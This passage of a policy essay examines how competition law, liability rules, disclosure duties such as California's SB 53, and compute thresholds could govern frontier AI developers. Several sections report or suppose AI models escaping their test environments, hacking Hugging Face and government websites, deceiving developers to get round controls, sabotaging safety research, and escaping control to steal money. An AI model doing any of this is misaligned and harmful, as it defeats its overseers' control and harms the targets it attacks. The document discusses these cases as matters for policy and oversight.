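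Starting with case-by-case decisions and moving to rules later gives officials the most discretion when they know the least, which is also when developers are forming habits and making investments that will last for years. Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that developers will plan around the leniency they expect. The agency may also never move to specific rules, because it gives up power by fixing its own criteria, and a developer on good terms with the agency may prefer to keep the criteria vague. A legislature could counter this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each decision and to turn repeated decisions into rules by a set date.

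A law need not treat every danger the same way. Weitzman's analysis suggests that limits on catastrophic risks should come first, even though they are among the hardest to write well. A statute could forbid the release of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, and give no one the power to waive the ban. The regulator could choose and revise the tests until experts agree on a protocol.

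## How would competition and liability rules govern AI developers?

Competition law and liability law already apply to AI developers, even without a statute on AI. Both consist mostly of general rules, and Eucken had a principle for each. They are awkward to combine because competition authorities want companies to keep competing, and a company in a hurry may risk harm that no court could make it pay for.

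### Why so few companies can compete

A frontier developer needs chips, data centres, money and a way to reach users. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips (analysts commonly put its share at 80% or more), and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The research firm Synergy estimated that Amazon had 29% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

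The companies that sell cloud computing to AI developers often invest in them too. By the end of 2024 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such deals required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The deals could also give the investor sensitive information about a developer whose models compete with its own.

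Distribution may matter most in the long run. A US court found in 2024 that Google handled about 90% of the country's internet searches. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Küsters, 2025) cites a December 2024 survey in which 27% of US respondents said they used AI tools instead of search engines. That shift could weaken Google's position, or extend it if Google's assistant comes preinstalled on most phones.

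### Merger control and the Digital Markets Act

Merger control is the oldest tool against concentration. Companies above a certain size have to notify an authority before they combine, and the authority can forbid the deal if it would harm competition. AI companies have often formed close ties without merging in the usual sense. The European Commission, for example, looked at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control.

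In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The European Commission thought this was a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, then withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court restricted such referrals. Legislators could close this gap with a general rule that treats hiring most of a company's staff and licensing its technology as a purchase, and that considers the price paid as well as past sales when deciding which deals to review.

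Merger control does little about power that a company already has. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in 2022, deals with that by imposing duties on "gatekeepers". The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two conditions:

- it has had annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
- it runs a listed service, such as a search engine or an operating system, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

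Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above competitors', and they must let competitors use the same functions of a phone's operating system that their own services use. A gatekeeper that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission does not have to prove in each case that the conduct harmed competition, so the DMA is much quicker to apply than ordinary competition law.

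The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) fits AI imperfectly, because legislators finished it shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Its list of services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models as such, so it mostly affects AI through older products. In January 2026, for example, the European Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android's functions to competing AI services and share search data with competitors, including chatbot providers. The duty is general, but officials decide what it requires of each company separately.

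### The Google and Meta cases

The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopoly, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. In September 2025, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He barred exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Google's AI app Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Both sides appealed.

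Nearly five years passed between the complaint and the remedy. The European Commission moved much faster against Meta, which had changed its terms so that other companies could no longer offer AI assistants on WhatsApp. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to let those companies back in while its investigation continued (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

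Meta had offered access for a fee, but the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors". The Commission's full decision, published in October, requires Meta to return to the old terms, including free service messages. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that officials also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now use a paid product for free.

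Meta has a point about the price. An order to give access has little effect unless someone sets the price, so the Commission has in effect set a price of zero for a named company, much as Miksch wanted an authority to set prices for monopolies. But the order is quite different from a minister favouring a chosen firm, because it rests on a law that applies to every dominant company, it has an end date, and a court can overturn it. If the Commission had waited five years, there might also have been no competitors left to protect.

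Küsters, writing for the Centre for European Policy, wants competition authorities to look beyond prices and market access. He argues that a chatbot provider can combine a dominant market position, detailed knowledge of each user and the ability to promote certain values. The provider would influence users through the training data, filters on what the model may discuss, and the way the model phrases answers. He recommends firmly enforcing merger control and the Digital Markets Act, and finding new ways to measure how diverse public debate remains.

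One of his examples partly supports the opposite view. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave a nuanced answer about Taiwan's status when people ran it on their own laptops, but a vaguer one through DeepSeek's official app. The app's filter affected the answer, but users who disliked it could run the model themselves. That is a reason to keep alternatives available, which competition law can do. It is a weaker reason to measure the diversity of debate, because an official would then have to decide which opinions were missing.

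### When rivalry makes AI less safe

More competition usually gives customers better products, but it may also lead developers to skip precautions to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

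Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. The teams then reason as follows:

1. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the cut gains the team ε × *s* × *e*/μ.
3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and would now face a slightly higher risk of disaster. That costs it ε/*n*.
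4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1, which means that a team with no precautions could just make up for the largest possible gap in ability:

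| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Increasing the number of teams from two to five makes a disaster more likely in every column. However, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Disaster is also more likely when teams have information about capability than when they have none. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a close competitor has less room for caution.

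Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is nearly the opposite of what a competition authority would advise. But their model doesn't include laws. If a legislature required every team to keep its safety level *s* at 0.9 or above, five hostile teams that knew nothing of one another's abilities would all choose 0.9, and the risk would fall from 80% to 10%. All would slow down equally, so none would lose ground to the others. A general safety rule can therefore do more than a merger if inspectors can measure safety and the rule covers every serious competitor, including foreign ones.

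The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Real developers can share a market, and some customers will avoid a model with a bad safety record. A single merged laboratory would also have the concentrated private power that worried Böhm, and there would be no other developer to compare it with.

### May competing laboratories agree to slow down?

Some chief executives of large AI companies have publicly supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If they agreed to slow down together, they might break the law. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models looks a lot like a promise to limit output.

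Good intentions are a poor defence in competition law. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing to the US Supreme Court that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a private group could not overrule it.

EU law leaves somewhat more room for agreements between competitors. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models, because the savings for buyers and the environmental benefits outweighed the loss of choice. AI developers could make a similar case, but they would have to show that the benefits outweigh the loss, and the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe that has never happened is harder to show than savings on electricity bills.

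Developers can cooperate in many useful ways with little legal risk in the United States or Europe. They can usually share methods for testing models or warn one another about security flaws, as long as they do not also exchange prices or release plans. Under a US statute first passed in 1984, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if a court later finds a violation. Developers may also lobby together for a law that binds them all.

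Antitrust law therefore mainly obstructs the agreements that would do most to slow a race. Congress could exempt these agreements, but the largest developers would then write the terms and could favor themselves over newcomers. A statutory limit would avoid that problem. Antitrust law also doesn't prevent a company from pausing alone. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In the racing model, however, a team that pauses alone is likely to lose to one that continues.

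### How damages change what a developer does

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm, because they may have to pay for the harm their models cause. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two main versions. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have.

Suppose a model could cause harm of 1,000, and its developer can choose among three safety programmes:

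| Spending on safety | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 5% | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 3% | 30 | 90 |

Society does best if the developer spends 20. Under strict liability, the developer bears the total in the last column, so it spends 20. Under negligence, a court that understands the figures will require it to spend 20, so the developer spends exactly that and owes nothing if an accident happens.

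The two rules lead to different decisions about whether to release the model at all. If the release is worth 50 and costs society 70, it should not happen. Under strict liability, the developer would face the full 70 and cancel the release. Under negligence, it would compare 50 with its own spending of 20 and go ahead. Shavell shows that this is a general weakness of negligence, because courts judge how carefully a company acted and rarely ask how often it should have acted. For AI, the question of how often would include how many models a company releases and how widely it distributes them.

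Strict liability is also easier for judges to apply. They have to measure the harm and establish who caused it, but they do not have to decide how much testing a frontier model needs, which experts dispute. And it influences decisions that no court will ever see, such as whether an engineer follows up an odd test result.

But strict liability can prevent worthwhile releases. If the release in the example were also worth 40 to users beyond what they paid, the total benefit would be 90 and the release would be worthwhile, but the developer would still cancel it because it earns only 50. Strict liability can also make users careless. A hospital that expects full compensation for a model's errors has less reason to check the model's advice, so courts often reduce or refuse damages when the victim was negligent too. That objection hardly applies to a pandemic or a failed power grid, because the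 victims could have done nothing to prevent it. US courts already reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and the main question is whether frontier AI belongs in that category.

### When damages are too small to matter

Both rules assume that the injured people sue, win and collect. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which he published in a journal the following year, examined what happens when they do not. A company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make this sum as small as possible:

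x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that anyone sues successfully, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the company owns. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y*, because nobody can collect more than the company owns.

If a company is worth 100 and its model has a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000, the expected harm is 100. But the company can lose at most 100, so it expects to pay only 1. A safeguard that costs 2 and halves the risk would save the public 50 but save the company only 0.5, so a company that cares only about profit will not buy it. Once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, even a tenfold increase in that harm does not change the company's decision.

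The leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay for the damage from the $1 billion incident that SB 53 describes, but not from a pandemic that killed millions. A small developer, or a subsidiary that a large one set up to hold its riskiest work, could go bankrupt over much smaller damages.

*q* is lower when causation is hard to prove. If a terrorist uses several chatbots, a textbook and a friend's advice, a court may never establish which of them enabled the attack. *q* is also lower when harm is spread across many people. If a faulty model costs ten million people five dollars each, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer. With a one-in-four chance of a successful suit, the company in the example would expect to pay 0.25.

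Regulation avoids these problems because a developer has to meet the standard before anything goes wrong. But in Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Relatively safe companies then spend too much on safety and dangerous ones too little. A regulator could examine each frontier developer and tailor the standard, but it would have to use more discretion.

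His main conclusion is that regulation and liability usually work best together. The regulator can set a somewhat lower standard than it otherwise would, because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. A law that gave developers immunity for meeting the standard would remove that incentive. But if companies can pay for only a tiny part of the harm, or almost never face a suit, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

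Shavell also considered a case in which the regulator knows something that companies do not. For example, an intelligence service might know that a terrorist group lacks only one step in making a weapon. A developer that underestimated the danger would take too little care, even if it could pay every claim. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), added administrative costs to the comparison. It concluded that serious hazards to health and the environment generally call for direct regulation, while liability is appropriate for the typical accident. By that reasoning, courts could handle most chatbot errors, but a legislature should not rely on courts to prevent a catastrophe.

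### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

One possible fix is to require developers to buy insurance. If the company worth 100 had to carry cover for 10,000, an insurer that understood the risk would charge a premium of about 100. The safeguard that costs 2 would halve the premium, so the company would now buy it.

This depends on whether the insurer can see the safeguard and judge its value. Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. They also limit what they will pay for any single event. The United States has dealt with this problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor owners to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Federal law caps their liability at that total, so the largest possible accidents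 remain partly uninsured.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another fix in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would apply strict liability to frontier AI and add punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been much larger. The punitive damages would reflect the risk the developer imposed on everyone else. An example might be an AI system that escapes its developer's control, steals a modest sum and is then shut down.

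In the earlier example, the developer must face an expected payment of 100. If the same flaw typically causes two small accidents, courts could award 50 for each, and the company would have just enough to pay. If it causes a small accident only once in every five releases, the award would have to be 500, five times what the company is worth. Weil's proposal therefore works best for dangers that often cause small accidents before a large one. It would do little about a system that behaved well until it could do serious damage, which is why he would combine it with compulsory insurance.

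Courts would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and expert witnesses could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Existing US law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that these awards should rarely reach ten times the victim's own loss, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Legislation could change the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the Supreme Court's two limits, which rest on the Constitution.

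### New product liability rules in the EU

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

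A new Product Liability Directive covers some of the same issues. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable when defects cause death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of personal data. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

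The directive thus addresses the difficulty of proving a claim, but not harm that exceeds a company's assets. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business that loses money in an AI-assisted cyberattack must rely on other laws. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Frontier developers might use that defence often, since they do not fully understand how their models work.

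### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts have gone further in practice, though they have settled very little. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and accepted, at that stage, that the app could count as a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on that question. Many other families have since sued OpenAI. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced further negligence claims, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

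State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, filing eight suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Suits like these help when harm is spread across many people, because an attorney general can act for those who would never sue alone. The eight states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

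Florida, which had sued in June, went further in September by asking a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. It used the company's own safety warnings as evidence (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). That tactic could backfire if it leads developers to keep their safety concerns private. A statute could make this less likely by requiring every developer to report certain risks and limiting how plaintiffs may use the reports.

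In the broadest case, filed on 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public at large. They cite incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked government websites. Florida's request was still pending the day after the filing, according to Claims Journal.

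In cases like these, the plaintiffs want a judge to steer the outcome rather than award damages for harm. The judge would have to work from the word "unfair", which doesn't specify which models are too dangerous, and would have no technical staff to help. A Senate draft that would write a duty of care into federal law could give courts more guidance. A judge does, however, have to hear both sides and give reasons, and the companies can appeal.

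An order against all five companies would also impose the joint slowdown that they could not safely agree on themselves. But it would not bind other developers, such as those in China or an American company that the nonprofits left out. OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar complaint about Florida's request, calling for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

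## How do disclosure duties and thresholds work, and where do they fail?

Most of what anyone knows about a frontier model comes from the company that built it, and disclosure duties require the company to share some of what it knows. To avoid burdening every software firm, legislators apply these duties only above a measurable threshold, such as a set amount of training compute or revenue.

### What developers must reveal

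California's SB 53 is fairly typical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same few measures, including published safety frameworks and risk assessments, recur in US state bills and international rules. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, provides for five kinds of disclosure by large developers:

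| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | After a yearly review, and within 30 days of any material change |
| Summary of tests for catastrophic risk, with results and the role of outside evaluators | The public | By the release of each new model |
| Summary of risks from using models inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
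| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Employees' warnings | The Attorney General, federal authorities or the company's managers | Whenever an employee chooses |

The framework must explain, among other things, how developers decide whether a capability is dangerous, how they use outside assessors and how they protect their model weights from theft. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

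The public will learn much less than officials do. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of incidents and employees' reports without naming anyone. Hadfield defends similar secrecy for her proposed register by comparing it to taxation, where officials see commercial details that the public does not. Developers may well be franker with an agency than with the public, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the agency acts on what it learns.

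Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its disclosures. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law, and large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this protection. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across a suppressed test result might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53.

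### How disclosure changes what developers do

A published safety plan protects people only if someone acts on it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, expect investors, business customers, regulators and campaigners to act on these plans.

Investors can use a plan to judge how exposed a developer is to accidents and lawsuits. If the plan has no procedure for stopping a dangerous release, they may demand a higher return, which makes carelessness more expensive. But like liability, this pressure is weak for harm beyond what the company could pay, because investors have little reason to worry about it.

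Business customers care about disclosure because a bank or hospital that builds on a model may inherit its faults. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose considerably more than others. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may disclose more because their customers insist, but they also have fewer secrets to protect than the frontier developers. Hadfield would penalise buyers that fail to check her register, and their software might have to check it with every request to the model.

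California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A published plan could also help someone who sues for negligence, since a judge can compare what the developer did with what it said it would do.

Regulators gain most from comparing developers' disclosures. If one company reports that its model has a dangerous ability, officials can ask whether the others have tested for it. They can also learn what to require, because when one developer commits to an outside audit, its competitors can hardly claim that such audits are impractical.

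### How much developers disclose, and whether they keep their promises

Disclosure duties work only if the disclosures are specific. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits.

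Wan and colleagues looked at a broader range of information about each company's main model, from its training data to its economic effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because of new questions and new companies, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI each lost more than ten points. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one, which suggests that reputation is a fairly weak incentive.

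The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts assessed nine companies.

| Study | Companies | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | Safety frameworks, on 65 criteria | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 | Public information about main models, out of 100 | 14 to 95, average 41 |
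| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Safety practices, on 37 indicators | Three F grades; the best was C+ |

None of these scores measures safety directly. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies promised, and their benchmark was demanding for such a young industry. The Future of Life Institute had to trust official company reports. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is as much a political position as a safety practice. The studies still found thin disclosures despite using different methods.

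There is much less evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks. The first public dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such models, in case they deceived their developers or sabotaged safety research. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of that ability. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

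Whoever was right, the dispute exposes a weakness in the law. Developers write the plans that bind them, so a cautious lawyer would advise them to promise less. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do, so competition may explain these changes better than the law does. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 more broadly for producing statements of intention instead of verified compliance. An earlier bill would have required audits, but the governor vetoed it.

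A legislature could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for every framework, which it could draw from companies' existing practices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that followed the best existing practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Incident reporting failed in a different way. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this even though SB 53 did not require it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the statute's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

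State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within days of the hack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. The law's definition of an incident is also a threshold, and the legislature had set it so high that officials would learn of a near miss only if the developer chose to tell them.

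### Calculating training compute

The best-known thresholds for AI use training compute, which engineers estimate with a short formula:

C = 6ND

*N* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. *D* is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change to reduce the error, for a total of about six.

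A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only 36% of California's 10^26. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

The main advantage of this measure is that a developer knows *N* and *D* before training starts. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards *N*. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out most later training, which California's definition includes.

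Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the things companies disclose least, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has crossed the threshold. A regulator who suspects that it has may need to estimate both numbers or demand the records.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A developer could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. If this continued long enough, someone might be able to train a dangerous model on hardware that no inspector would notice.

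Developers can also reduce the compute a new model needs by building on an existing one. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a large one and acquires much of its ability with far less compute. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California's definition adds the original run's compute to a fine-tuned model's total, but does not mention the compute used to train the large model in distillation.

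The most awkward problem is inference compute, the computation a model uses after training to produce answers. A model can often solve a harder problem if it generates a long chain of reasoning, or many attempts, before it answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) offers the rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or roughly five.

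By that rule, the model in the example would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP if it used ten times as much computing per answer. Its performance would match that of a model above California's threshold, even though the compute counted under the law would be well below it. In Ord's own example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform at about the level of one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

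The rule is rough because extra reasoning helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and the gains from many methods level off. A company that uses 100 times as much computing per answer can also serve only 1% as many requests with the same chips. A small model that uses a lot of computing per answer is therefore more likely to be dangerous when used by a few people than by millions. That limit offers little protection against weapons design, where a single good answer might be enough.

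Legislators could try to count inference compute too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But the same model would then be above the threshold for a customer who paid for long reasoning and below it for one who did not. Ord points out that the law would have to identify dangerous uses instead of dangerous models, and uses are much harder to monitor. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that better algorithms would weaken a limit on inference compute, as they do a limit on training compute.

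### When a rule stops serving its purpose

Training compute is an easily measured proxy for the danger legislators care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, defines governance misspecification as what occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule may cover things it should leave alone, miss things it should cover, or both.

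American export controls on supercomputers show how a fixed threshold can become outdated. In 1991, to keep rival states from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons, the government restricted exports of any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon became much faster, and the rule began to cover ordinary products that foreign companies also sold. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure.

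By then a bigger problem than the number was that buyers could get around any limit by ordering enough small machines. In the late 1990s engineers had learned to link many cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

Updating a threshold helps when the proxy still works and only the right level has changed. Better training algorithms create roughly that problem for AI, so a regulator can respond by changing the threshold. Inference compute is more like the clusters, because developers can use it to reach the same capability and the measure does not count it.

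Whether a regulator should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to keep covering every model as dangerous as those it covers today should fall as algorithms improve, but one meant to cover only the frontier should rise as developers train larger models. SB 53 does not resolve this conflict. It directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition at the frontier, but the legislature accepts in its opening findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. Hadfield had a third purpose in setting her register's first threshold just above the largest model then available, which was to cover the models officials knew least about. She did not claim that danger began there.

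*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can interpret the proxy in light of that purpose, and regularly reviewing whether the rule still works. A statement of purpose would be especially useful here because an agency could use it to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### Other places to draw the line

Legislators can use a different proxy, or let an agency revise the one they have. The main options compare roughly as follows:

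| Threshold | Can a developer tell in advance? | How well does it track danger? | Who has to use judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue or spending | Usually | Poorly | Hardly anyone |
| Fixed training compute | Yes | Fairly well at first, then worse | Hardly anyone |
| Training compute, updated by an agency | Until the next update | Better, if updates are prompt | The agency, at each update |
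| Tested capability | Only after some training | Best, if the tests are good | Testers, for every model |

Company size mainly indicates which developers can afford to comply with a duty. That is a sensible reason to use it alongside compute, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold, but size is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product to sell yet would have no revenue, so it would not need a safety framework. A threshold based on research spending would cover it, though the company and the regulator might then disagree about what counts as research. Smaller developers with frontier models must also report incidents in California, but the state's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it provides no penalty if a smaller one fails to report.

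A threshold based on tested capability is much closer to what legislators care about. For example, it could apply to any model that helps novices complete a set share of the steps in making a pathogen, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Developers could not avoid it through distillation or better algorithms. But a developer could not be sure of its duties until it had trained the model, and someone would have to choose the tasks, the pass mark and the amount of inference compute. The amount of inference compute matters a great deal because a model might stay below the threshold with a minute to reason but exceed it with a day.

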